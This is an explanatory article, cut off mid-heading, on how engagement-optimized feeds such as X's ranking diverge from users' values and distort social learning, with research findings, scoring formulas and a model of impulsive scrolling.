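# Functional misalignment between AI systems and social goals in networks and information ecosystems

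## What functional misalignment means

Functional misalignment is a systematic mismatch between what developers optimize an AI system to do and the human or social purpose that people expect it to serve. The mismatch can arise even when the system isn't malfunctioning. Psychologists who study social media began using the term this way in 2023 to explain how software that holds attention very well can leave people with a worse understanding of one another. Later work has extended the term to interactions between people and AI systems more generally.

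Twitter's main feed in early 2023 is a well-documented case. The company ordered posts by the reactions it predicted from each user. This worked in the sense that people spent more time on the platform than they did with a feed of the newest posts from accounts they followed, according to the company's own randomized tests. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked users whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Across all topics, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a unit based on the typical spread of a measure). But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than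 the political tweets from the newest-first set, by 0.18 SD, and the ranked ones were far angrier, by 0.75 SD.

These preference effects are small, the sample skewed young and Democratic, and the ranking served users poorly only on political posts. Still, the ranking kept people on the site longer while it showed them political posts they would rather not have seen.

### Ranking, engagement and proxies

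A ranking algorithm chooses and orders the posts, videos or links a user sees. On large platforms it works mainly by predicting engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would retweet it, reply to it, or linger on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it, according to reporting from December 2021 that Milli and colleagues cite. The algorithm combines such predictions into a score that determines the order.

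Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. A platform can log a click, but it cannot directly measure whether a post was worth someone's time. Treating the click as a sign of what the person wants relies on revealed preference, which is what people appear to want based on what they do. Stated preference is what they say they want when asked. Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preference more, because survey answers may fail to predict behaviour and respondents may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Platforms also collect stated preferences, through short surveys about single posts and buttons such as "Show less", but these answers are much rarer than clicks and harder to predict, so engagement still dominates the ranking.

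Engagement is a proxy for different goals depending on whose interests are considered. Viewing time is close to the goal itself for a company that sells advertising, because the company earns more when people stay longer, but it is at best a rough sign of value to the user.

### Two definitions

*Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* (Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues, 2023) argues that when people learn from each other, they give extra weight to information that is prestigious, about their own group, moral or emotional (PRIME). This was useful in small communities, because copying successful people is efficient, and noticing who breaks the rules lets a group sanction them and keep cooperating. Ranking algorithms amplify the same kinds of information because they hold attention. William Brady, the paper's first author, wrote in The Conversation that "social learning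 supports cooperation and problem-solving", whereas social media algorithms "are designed to increase engagement", and "we call this mismatch functional misalignment".

On this account, functional misalignment arises between two things that have different functions, though each may work well on its own. In Northwestern University's *Social media algorithms exploit how we learn from our peers* (2023), Brady says that nobody built the algorithm to disrupt cooperation, but "its goals are different". The predicted harm is to people's beliefs about each other. Users who mostly see extreme posts may misjudge what the majority of a group thinks, and prestige stops being a useful signal of success once anyone can fake it online.

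The other main, more recent definition comes from Lerman (2026). *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* describes "a systematic mismatch between what algorithmic systems are optimized to do" (accurately predict observable behaviour) and "the underlying human goals these predictions are intended to serve". Her examples of such goals are satisfying users' preferences, values, needs and well-being.

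The definitions will usually agree about political feeds. They differ elsewhere because Brady's concerns a capacity that works between people, while Lerman's list begins with the individual user. If someone watches woodworking videos until two in the morning and regrets it, the feed has served that person badly in Lerman's sense, though it taught them nothing false about anybody. Another of Lerman's examples is MusicLab, an experiment in which participants rated songs by unknown artists, listed in order of earlier downloads. Songs that were lucky early on attracted more downloads, a few songs took most of the total, and popularity turned out to be a poor guide to quality as measured in a control condition. The experiment involved no personalization or politics, but Lerman counts it as functional misalignment because popularity was used as a proxy for quality.

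Milli and colleagues also ran a simulation that shows the opposite divergence. They re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The pattern may not hold on a real platform, because the pool of tweets was so small. If it does, the new feed is an improvement under a definition based on users' preferences, but under one based on social learning, it remains unclear whether readers understand their opponents any better.

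Algorithmic selection is not inherently misaligned under either definition. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* models a population in which people learn skills either from each other or from an algorithm. The algorithm has access to the payoff of every skill and recommends the one with the highest payoff among those one level above what the person has mastered. Its objective therefore matches the benefit by construction. Real platforms have no such list of payoffs, so they need proxies.

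Lerman also proposes that the mismatch arises through three mechanisms that work together. First, fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than considered judgements, and therefore easier to predict, so a system that optimizes for predictable behaviour will favour whatever provokes them. Second, people's behaviour becomes training data that changes the algorithm, which changes what they see and how they then behave. This feedback can turn small early differences into large ones. Third, across millions of users, these loops produce collective effects that no one chose, such as polarization and false beliefs about what others approve of. The paper presents a framework and a research agenda, with no experiment of its own. It draws on separate studies for each mechanism, and its claim that the three together account for outcomes as different as polarization and adolescent distress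 is a hypothesis. Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute the causal effect of social media on mental health.

### Malfunction, disobedience and misuse

Lerman writes that functional misalignment "is not a prediction error". A system that perfectly predicts which content will hold attention, and then shows it, has succeeded at its task. Most of the harms people blame on algorithms are something else, and a rough test for telling them apart is whether the harm would shrink if the system got better at its job. Better prediction would fix a spam filter that lets spam through, but a more accurate version of Twitter's 2023 feed would presumably have found the infuriating political posts more reliably. Lerman argues that greater accuracy under a misaligned objective may even speed up the harm, and that more data of the same kind will not help, since "accumulating more of the wrong signal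 does not produce the right answer".

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned when the goals it pursues are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two is due to externalities, which are effects on others who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated.

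Two examples show direct alignment failing. Ted wants unbiased decisions, so he removes race from the data for his résumé-screening tool, but the tool infers race from names, addresses and schools and reproduces the bias. Tim, on his way to a party at eleven at night, asks his phone to call "Jon", and it calls his boss and wakes him. In both cases the system did something its user had not asked for, whereas Twitter asked for engagement and got it.

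Korinek and Balwit tell two versions of a story about a third character, Mark, who builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network and increases political polarization. In one version, he learns of this and does not change course, which they class as a failure of social alignment. In the other, he is dismayed, and they class the result as a failure of direct alignment because he cared about more than engagement and gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and its effects on users are the same in both versions, and only Mark's attitude differs. Functional misalignment covers both because it depends on the relation between the system's objective and its purpose, and can be established without knowing what the operator was thinking. That is a practical advantage for outside researchers, who can collect a feed but cannot observe a company's intentions.

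Functional misalignment is different from disobedience. In *Position*, a conceptual paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals that researchers all call "AI alignment". Task reliability means that a system does what its developers or users want. Takeover avoidance concerns future systems that might pursue their own objectives and hide them from the people in charge. Social judiciousness means that a system, in actual use, does not create or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommender that maximizes clicks and fosters addiction can be reliable at its task without being socially judicious. Functional misalignment is one way this can happen. Jha and colleagues also count biased training data and malicious use among the sources of socially harmful AI, and they argue for keeping the sources separate because each needs its own remedy.

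### Constant mismatch and drift

Neither definition requires the mismatch to grow. A feed could favour angry posts by the same margin for ten years and be functionally misaligned throughout. Drift is the further claim that the mismatch grows as the system and its users adapt to each other, and this claim needs separate evidence.

Such evidence is hard to get from the usual comparisons. Suppose that 30 per cent of the posts in a ranked feed are angry, against 20 per cent in a chronological feed (one that shows the newest posts first). Over the following year, authors notice that angry posts spread further and write more of them, and the ranked feed reaches 45 per cent. The chronological feed draws on the same authors, so it rises too, perhaps to 35. The gap is still ten points, and a researcher who looked only at the gap would report that nothing had changed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge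 this problem in their design, which compared the two feeds at a single point in time. The ranking affects what people write and whom they follow, and both eventually change the chronological feed used as the baseline.

A widening gap can also be misleading. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment that Brady's group ran on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the vote and by nearly 80 per cent after it. Because the election took place in between, we cannot tell from the increase alone whether it came from mutual adaptation or a change in the news.

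Users' preferences can also change, and Lerman lists this preference drift among the effects of feedback. It complicates measuring misalignment by asking people what they want. If years of exposure lead people to like what the feed shows them, the gap between the feed and their stated preferences will shrink. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the earlier or the later preferences should count. Lerman recommends following the same people over time, which would at least reveal the change.

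### Three test cases

A feed that users enjoy but that gives them a false picture of other people is still misaligned by Brady's definition. By Lerman's, it depends on whether users' "needs" include an accurate view of their neighbours. She counts norm misperception (false beliefs about what others commonly do or approve of) among the collective harms, which suggests that she thinks they do. The Bluesky experiment measured both enjoyment and accuracy. Users of the engagement-based feed underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. A redesigned feed that limited the reach of the most extreme and prolific accounts made those judgements more accurate, and after the election its users also reported enjoying the platform more than users of the engagement-based feed did. Enjoyment and accuracy can therefore improve together, but they won't necessarily do so.

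Suppose instead that the feed informs people well but they dislike it. Whether it is functionally misaligned depends on its purpose. If a public broadcaster runs the feed to inform citizens and optimizes it to do so, the objective matches the purpose, and users' displeasure is a drawback to weigh against the benefit. If the same feed is sold as entertainment, it has failed its purpose, however much people learn. Displeasure alone is therefore weak evidence of functional misalignment. It becomes stronger evidence when people keep using something they say they do not want, because the behaviour the system optimizes then visibly differs from the preference it was supposed to indicate.

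The hardest case is an operator who wants the harmful result. A government might optimize a feed for hostility in order to set two ethnic groups against each other. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, such a system is directly aligned and socially misaligned. It seems better to call this misuse than functional misalignment, although the second term could also apply, since the feed's users came for news and company. When harm is a by-product, a better objective removes it, with a sacrifice the operator might accept. An operator who wants the harm has no use for a better objective, so the problem belongs to law and politics. Mark, who sees the polarization and carries on, is still a case of functional misalignment because he tolerates the harm without seeking it. The distinction between misuse and functional misalignment therefore does depend on intention, and in real companies it will sometimes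 be hard to draw.

### Whose goals count

All three verdicts depended on a purpose that somebody had to choose. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) ask whether an algorithm should follow the values of its designers, the average user, or each individual user. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, scored the values expressed by posts in their feeds, and correlated the two rankings, where +1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the algorithm amplified among those posts were negatively correlated with their own (−0.15). This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly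 positive. The choice of whose values to follow matters because the same algorithm may be misaligned for Democrats and roughly neutral for Republicans.

Organizations that run recommender systems also have a claim on what those systems should do. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) notes that most research on aligning recommendations has taken the individual user's perspective. It proposes a method that lets organizations such as mission-driven news publishers steer recommendations towards their own editorial goals, such as diversity, while keeping engagement and personalization. A reader who wants only football may object to more diverse recommendations, even if the publisher considers offering them central to the newspaper's purpose.

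Combining everyone's preferences may not identify a single social choice. Suppose three people vote on three feeds: chronological, engagement-based, and bridging (which favours content approved by people who usually disagree). Ann ranks them in that order. Ben prefers engagement, then bridging, then chronological. Carla prefers bridging, then chronological, then engagement. Two of the three prefer chronological to engagement, two prefer engagement to bridging, and two prefer bridging to chronological. Each feed therefore loses to another by majority vote, and none is society's choice. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that it affects every reasonable method of combining individual preferences short of dictatorship.

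Korinek and Balwit's definition requires only partial agreement about social goals. Society may be unable to rank outcome B against C and still agree that A is better than both. They call a system socially misaligned only when it contradicts such points of general agreement, and leave the rest to individual freedom or political argument. Harm to others is therefore not enough to make a system misaligned. A firm's AI system that takes customers from a rival harms that rival, but most societies accept competition. There is some evidence of agreement about divisive content. Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults said that platforms amplify negative and hostile content and should not. Agreement on such a broad statement may weaken quickly once people have to say which posts are hostile.

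One objection to the concept is that "misalignment" sounds like a technical finding but contains a judgement about what is good. Jha and colleagues complain more generally that the many meanings of "alignment" hide normative disagreements behind apparently technical language. They point to the EU's AI Act, which mentions alignment with human intent without specifying which of several kinds an auditor should test for. The objection also applies to Brady's appeal to the *function* of social learning. Lerman says human cognition evolved to track reputations, detect threats and form coalitions, and a feed full of tribal hostility might serve coalition-building well. Treating cooperation as the function that matters is therefore a choice, even if few people would disagree with it.

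Alignment is a relation, so researchers can state what they are comparing with what before they collect any data. The result then holds relative to that standard, whether or not the reader shares it. Epstein and colleagues used people's self-reported values as the standard, while other researchers have used the accuracy of beliefs. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies, with 7,295 participants in a simulated social network, that compared what people thought others commonly posted under different rankings. Engagement-based ranking led them to overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content, and a bridging algorithm led them to underestimate some of it. The bridging feed would therefore have met a standard of less hostility, but it failed the standard of accuracy. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms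 affect the beliefs people form*, a preregistered experiment, also treats users' beliefs as the outcome and varies the metrics behind the ranking. Welfare is another possible standard, and Lerman wants researchers to measure it directly alongside behaviour.

Each standard has a weakness. People may state values that flatter them. Assessing accuracy requires an independent measure of what other people really think, and welfare changes slowly and has many causes besides a feed. Naming a standard also does not establish that a platform ought to meet it, but it does separate that question from whether the platform meets it. One can accept that X's feed ran against the stated values of most of the Democrats in a sample and still deny that a feed should be built around anybody's stated values.

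## How engagement ranking substitutes behaviour for value

A company that wants its feed to respect people's values, or to leave them with accurate beliefs, has to express that goal as a score that software can calculate for thousands of posts as soon as someone opens the app. Large platforms mostly calculate this score from predicted engagement. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and it gives very little weight to the user's considered opinion of a post.

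### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X's "For You" feed begins with a pool of candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a retrieval model adds others from strangers. A second model then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that X has set for that action, adds up the results, and puts the highest totals first. X outlined this process in the documentation for the code it released early in 2026. As a formula:

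score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

This invented example has two posts and two actions, a like and a reply. A like has a weight of 1, and the table shows each post's score under two different weights for a reply.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 0.5 | Score if a reply has weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
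| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.105 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.84 |

Suppose a reader is more likely to like post A but more likely to reply to post B. Post A scores higher if a reply counts for half as much as a like, but post B scores much higher if a reply counts for ten times as much, even though the reader and the posts are the same. Post B could be a friend asking which flat to rent or a stranger insulting the reader's home town, and its score would be the same as long as the predicted chances of a like and a reply were the same.

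JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post, traces a real feed request through the code that X published in August 2026. The post relies on an AI-assisted reading of the code, so its figures may contain errors. According to the post, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts and makes about sixty predictions for each, including whether the user will mute the author or report the post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234. The software then adjusts the totals, for instance by marking down further posts by the same author and multiplying the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. Fifty posts remain, and the user sees 35 of them.

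The formula applies those weights to predictions about a single viewer, not to the likes and reports a post already has, so the people who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes had misread it. If the predicted chance that a user will report a post is one in 10,000, the score falls by 0.0234, and a 4.7 per cent chance of a like makes up for it.

X gives some replies more weight than others. According to JOPR, the weight of a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20 if the author and the viewer follow each other. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another AI-assisted reading of the code, reports that X later added labels for posts that fish for replies, and that by X's own description predicted replies do not count towards such a post's score. He could not confirm that the labels were affecting the feed yet. Because these rules depend on who is talking and whether the post fishes for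 replies, a sincere insult that starts a furious exchange between two people who follow each other could still get the full weight of 20.

### What X has published, and when

Published weights go out of date quickly. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes. In JOPR's reading of the August 2026 code, it was worth ten. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* noted that the company had already changed the 2023 file once since publishing it. According to Mick, the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 in a later release.

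The releases have also varied in completeness. X first published its present system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called what X had released a "redacted" version of the algorithm in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). On 13 August 2026 X published a codebase 10 to 15 times larger. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X said outside researchers had independently trained and run its scoring model before the release. This release included the weights, but X withheld the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X said spammers could use them to evade detection, according to Business Standard's *X opens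 algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

Engadget describes X as the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code. Outsiders know less about the others, and what they know is often old, like the December 2021 reporting on TikTok.

Lerman supports transparency but denies that it cures misalignment. Publishing the code doesn't stop a feed from maximizing engagement, and users who understand exactly how the feed provokes them can still be provoked. The August release lets outsiders see which actions X rewards, but not whether a user who took one of those actions was glad to have seen the post.

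### The inversion problem

No platform records whether someone was glad to see a post, because that is a state of mind. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) uses its title for any task where the real goal is a mental state that must be inferred from behaviour. It compares such tasks to sonar. A submarine commander wants a picture of the surrounding water but gets only the time each sound takes to return. The crew can convert those times into distances because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity change the speed of sound. Without that knowledge, the crew could not work out the distances, however many pings they sent.

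A system can predict clicks accurately and still fail to give users what they want. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this kind of failure with an imagined "smart pantry" that learns what a household eats and reorders it. It keeps milk in stock and sends samples of unfamiliar food that the owner turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, which they had controlled by buying only a few small bags. The pantry starts ordering large bags, then increases the number as the owner eats them. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. The manufacturer profits only if owners enjoy the pantry in the long run, so greed cannot explain the result.

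Their main evidence from a real platform is a 2022 audit of Facebook by Mullainathan and others. In the United States, Facebook's main feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users, and the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content, and users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people think about more carefully, did not show the pattern. In a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results fit the idea that the feed had learned from quick, unconsidered reactions. The comparison between the two Facebook features is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the features differ in many ways besides how much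 thought they prompt.

The problem also affects software that automates expert judgement. Developers usually train X-ray software on what radiologists said about earlier images, because they rarely have an independent record of what was wrong with the patient. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Software that predicts their statements perfectly will reproduce those errors, even though the hospital wanted their expertise.

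Adding a second goal to the formula does not solve an inversion problem. A navigation app can trade a shorter route against lower fuel use because it has figures for both, but a platform that wants to trade engagement against satisfaction first needs a figure for satisfaction. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) also trace the problem to the psychology behind the data. They write that the problem "is not technological" and that modern algorithms are sophisticated and accurate.

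### Why more viewing can mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had already modelled the same difficulty formally in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Their model treats a person scrolling through a feed as two decision-makers. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive one, "system 1", the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The reflective one, "system 2", decides whether to continue only when the item doesn't appeal to system 1. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, knowing system 1's weakness. The model counts only system 2's benefit as the user's welfare.

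Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side, as long as it still wants more.
- W is what the user could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item sets off the impulse to continue. The paper calls this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. Then the reflective side has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling until an item fails to set off the impulse. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W, because the content no longer gives them anything. Adding the phases together gives:

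expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected value of a session would be negative, the user stays away, and its length and value are both zero. Otherwise, the impulsive phase makes the session longer and less valuable.

Some invented numbers show how much the two can differ. If W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.9, the reflective side wants ten items on average.

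| Moreishness (p) | Average items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| above about 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

A company that tests small changes and keeps whichever ones lengthen sessions will gradually move down this table. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest exactly where their value to the user reaches zero. Beyond that point users quit, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

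The company could not have detected this from session length alone. If it had instead improved its content so that the reflective side wanted fourteen items on average and the impulse never took over, sessions would also average fourteen items, but they would be worth 14 to the user, compared with 6 in the table.

Moreish content may also be better content, which the model can represent by letting v rise with moreishness, say as 2 + 0.4p. As moreishness increases, value and session length at first rise together, and a session of eleven items is worth 11. Value then falls while sessions keep getting longer, until a session of about 24 items is worth nothing to the user. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only up to about eleven items.

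Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants its users to be happy, so a change of business model alone would not solve the problem. An altruist who wrote a browser plugin to reorder the feed using only users' activity would face the same difficulty. The model is highly simplified, though, since every item comes from the same pool and the feed does not adjust during a session. It also assumes an answer to a philosophical question by treating the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. Someone who plans to watch a documentary, watches two hours of comedy instead and goes to bed happy might disagree. Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede in a footnote that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

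### When engagement is a fair sign of value

The same equations can be used to defend engagement. When p is zero, users stay only as long as they want to. If their visits get longer because the content holds their interest for longer, they are better off. Much of what people do online is probably like this. Someone who finishes a long article about bicycle repair, for example, has most likely got something out of it.

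Critics of engagement ranking accept much of the case for it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan write that automatic behaviour is usually very valuable to people and can even work better than deliberation in familiar settings. They also call a chronological feed cumbersome and unhelpful. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected.

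The defence can fail even without impulses. In the invented example, content that held the reflective side's interest for twenty items but was worth only 1.4 per item would double the length of a session and lower its value from 10 to 8. In practice, the platform also needs to know which content is like the milk and which is like the Doritos, and it can't tell from engagement, which is high for both.

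### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Hostile content is an obvious candidate for content that people engage with but don't value. In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Mateusz Stalinski and two colleagues recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, who installed a browser extension. One of the researchers describes the experiment in an article for ProMarket. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group. It used a low threshold, hiding anything that an algorithm predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

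People used the platforms less. On Facebook, their daily time fell by about 9 per cent, and they saw and clicked on fewer adverts. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 SD, a small effect. Users shifted part of the lost time to other social media, such as Reddit.

On the revealed-preference view, these users had lost something they wanted. The researchers tested that interpretation in a second experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much participants would need to be paid to read similar posts in a future task. If participants had clicked because they enjoyed toxic posts, they should have accepted less money to read more of them. The results were mixed, and some toxic posts made people worse off. Curiosity can therefore lead people to posts that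 do them no good, but the experiment does not show that toxic posts in general are bad for readers.

The field experiment also found that the posts users wrote became less toxic, even though the extension never hid users' own posts. This presumably benefited the people who read their posts, an effect that no measure of these users' own satisfaction would capture. Meanwhile, the platforms' algorithms kept selecting as much toxic content for these users as for everyone else.

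### Young adults and the news

One way to find out what people want from a feed is to let them design one. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed and interviewed Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts, half from low-quality sources such as conspiracy sites and highly partisan pages. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but they had engaged with both kinds about equally in the timed feed.

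This result is weaker than it looks. The final sample had only 20 people, and the researchers chose them all because they engaged with a kind of low-quality content to which they later gave one coin or none. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is, and the researchers did not set out to show that. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, so one coin was close to an equal share, and a person could qualify without disliking the content. The instructions also told participants to react instinctively to the first feed and to think about an ideal for the second. The 2026 study of values on X, which had 715 participants, is better evidence that feeds diverge from users' stated values.

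The interviews are more informative about what people would put in place of engagement. Each participant built a feed for a fictional young person from fifteen posts. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top and included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking did, which counts against the worry that people given the choice will exclude opposing views. But they were choosing for somebody else, and people may well choose healthier feeds for others than for themselves. The engagement ranking was also crude, since it used each post's total Facebook reactions with no personalization.

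One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many more. More accurate predictions of that person's likes would not have helped them.

### More data, or different data

Companies usually respond to such complaints by trying to know their users better, with finer tracking, longer histories and stronger models. Lerman objects that a longer history mostly adds more of the same impulsive reactions. A larger sample reduces noise but not bias. The model of the two-sided user supports her, because in it a company that knew the exact length of every session would still not know whether fourteen items were worth 14 or 6.

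Her argument applies to more data of the same kind but is much weaker against data of a different kind, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest several ways to use. A platform can compare actions that take different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. If the two differ sharply, impulse is a likely cause. It can also survey a small sample of users and apply the answers to similar people and similar content. If 50-year-olds regret the Doritos and 18-year-old athletes don't, the pantry can be stocked differently for each group without asking every household. Both methods have limits. Even the most deliberate action on record may be partly impulsive, so researchers need a psychological model to estimate what people would do if they thought more than they did in any recorded action.

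A partial correction can still be useful, as in search engines. People click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this habit by tracking eye movements, and engineers then built ranking methods that allow for it, improving the results without fully understanding what searchers were thinking.

Lerman cites two attempts to separate impulse from value in recommendations. Khambatta and colleagues (2023) tuned recommendations to people's ideal preferences and reported that this made users better off. That approach depends on people stating their ideals, and platforms get far fewer such statements than clicks. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 recommenders*, try to tell impulse from value by the timing of users' behaviour, which platforms already record.

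In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive and reflective sides of a user both affect how long a session lasts, but only the reflective side decides whether there will be another. A user's return therefore carries information about value that the length of a visit does not. That information may be limited, since the user in the table who gets a value of 1 from nineteen items returns just as reliably as the one who gets 10 from ten. The model also assumes that people think before they open the app, which may not be true when they open it out of habit.

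## How amplified content distorts what people learn about each other

People often notice when they scroll for too long. A false idea of what other people think is harder to notice, because the feed that produced it may be the only place they would check. Many such ideas come from social learning, or watching others and copying some of what they do. Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern's business school, gives the example of a middle-school pupil who works out which bands are cool from what classmates listen to. Nobody can watch everyone, so people give extra weight to certain sources and signals. Brady's PRIME account lists four kinds, each of which was useful for a different reason.

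### What the biases were for

Copying successful people spares a learner a lot of trial and error, but success can be hard to see. A newcomer to a fishing village may not be able to tell who catches the most fish, but she can see whom the others watch and ask for advice. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* describes a live quiz built around two conditions from a theory by Henrich and Gil-White. Following the person whom others copy most should help only if those others could see who was succeeding and the learner can't. Participants in the quiz could answer a question themselves or copy another member of their group, and a player's prestige was the number of times others had copied them. That number is useful to a learner only if the earlier copiers chose the player for her score rather than for some irrelevant reason.

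People learn from their own group partly because its members probably want similar things. A vegetarian gets more from another vegetarian's restaurant tips than from a steak lover's. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* calls the crudest form of this, learning only from one's own group, naïve ingroup bias. The paper argues that people use groups more cleverly, for instance to guess what a stranger likes before seeing the stranger choose anything. Group members also need shared norms to get along, and they learn those norms from each other.

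Moral signals help people identify rule-breakers, and emotional signals, which are often negative, can warn of something urgent. For example, if everyone in a market suddenly looks frightened, it is worth finding out why.

According to Kellogg Insight, PRIME information is most useful when it is rare and diagnostic. It is diagnostic if people who seem successful really are, and if behaviour that people call unethical really is. Rarity matters because a signal attached to everything no longer helps people decide what to pay attention to.

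Research on online outrage predates the PRIME account. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026), a study of TikTok and Instagram during the 2024 US presidential election, reviews some of it. Valenzuela, Piña and Ramírez found in 2017 that people shared news with a moral framing more than news framed around economics or human interest. In 2020, Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel used the term "moral contagion" for the way moralized political content spreads. Posts that evoke anger or disgust at other people strengthen readers' moral convictions and make them more eager to share. People also have an incentive to write such posts, because displaying their morals is psychologically rewarding and can earn them likes and shares. This research mostly explained why outrage spreads. The PRIME account added the ranking algorithm and the question of what readers conclude about other people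 from the posts they see.

### How the signals lose their value

Prestige is the easiest of the four to fake. Kellogg Insight mentions a photo studio that looks like a private jet and costs $64 an hour. Followers who take the photograph as evidence of wealth may follow the person's investment tips, and the number of people doing so then persuades others. The theory behind the quiz predicts that following the crowd won't help here, because nobody in the chain has seen actual success. The same problem can arise without deception. In MusicLab, some songs became popular mainly because of early luck.

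Amplification distorts ingroup information in a different way. The people in the feed may be members of the reader's party, but a ranking based on engagement favours those who provoke the strongest reactions. A reader who wants to know what their party thinks about immigration therefore learns what its most provocative members think. Likes add to the distortion, because five thousand likes on a post look like broad approval but may come from a tiny fraction of a party with millions of supporters.

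Moral and emotional signals become less reliable once people use them to gain reach. In The Conversation, Brady cites research suggesting that people who spread political misinformation use moral and emotional content, such as posts that provoke outrage, to get others to share it. Outrage is then as much a sign that someone wants an audience as a sign of wrongdoing. Even if every outraged post is sincere, amplification changes how common outrage appears.

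### How rare outrage comes to look common

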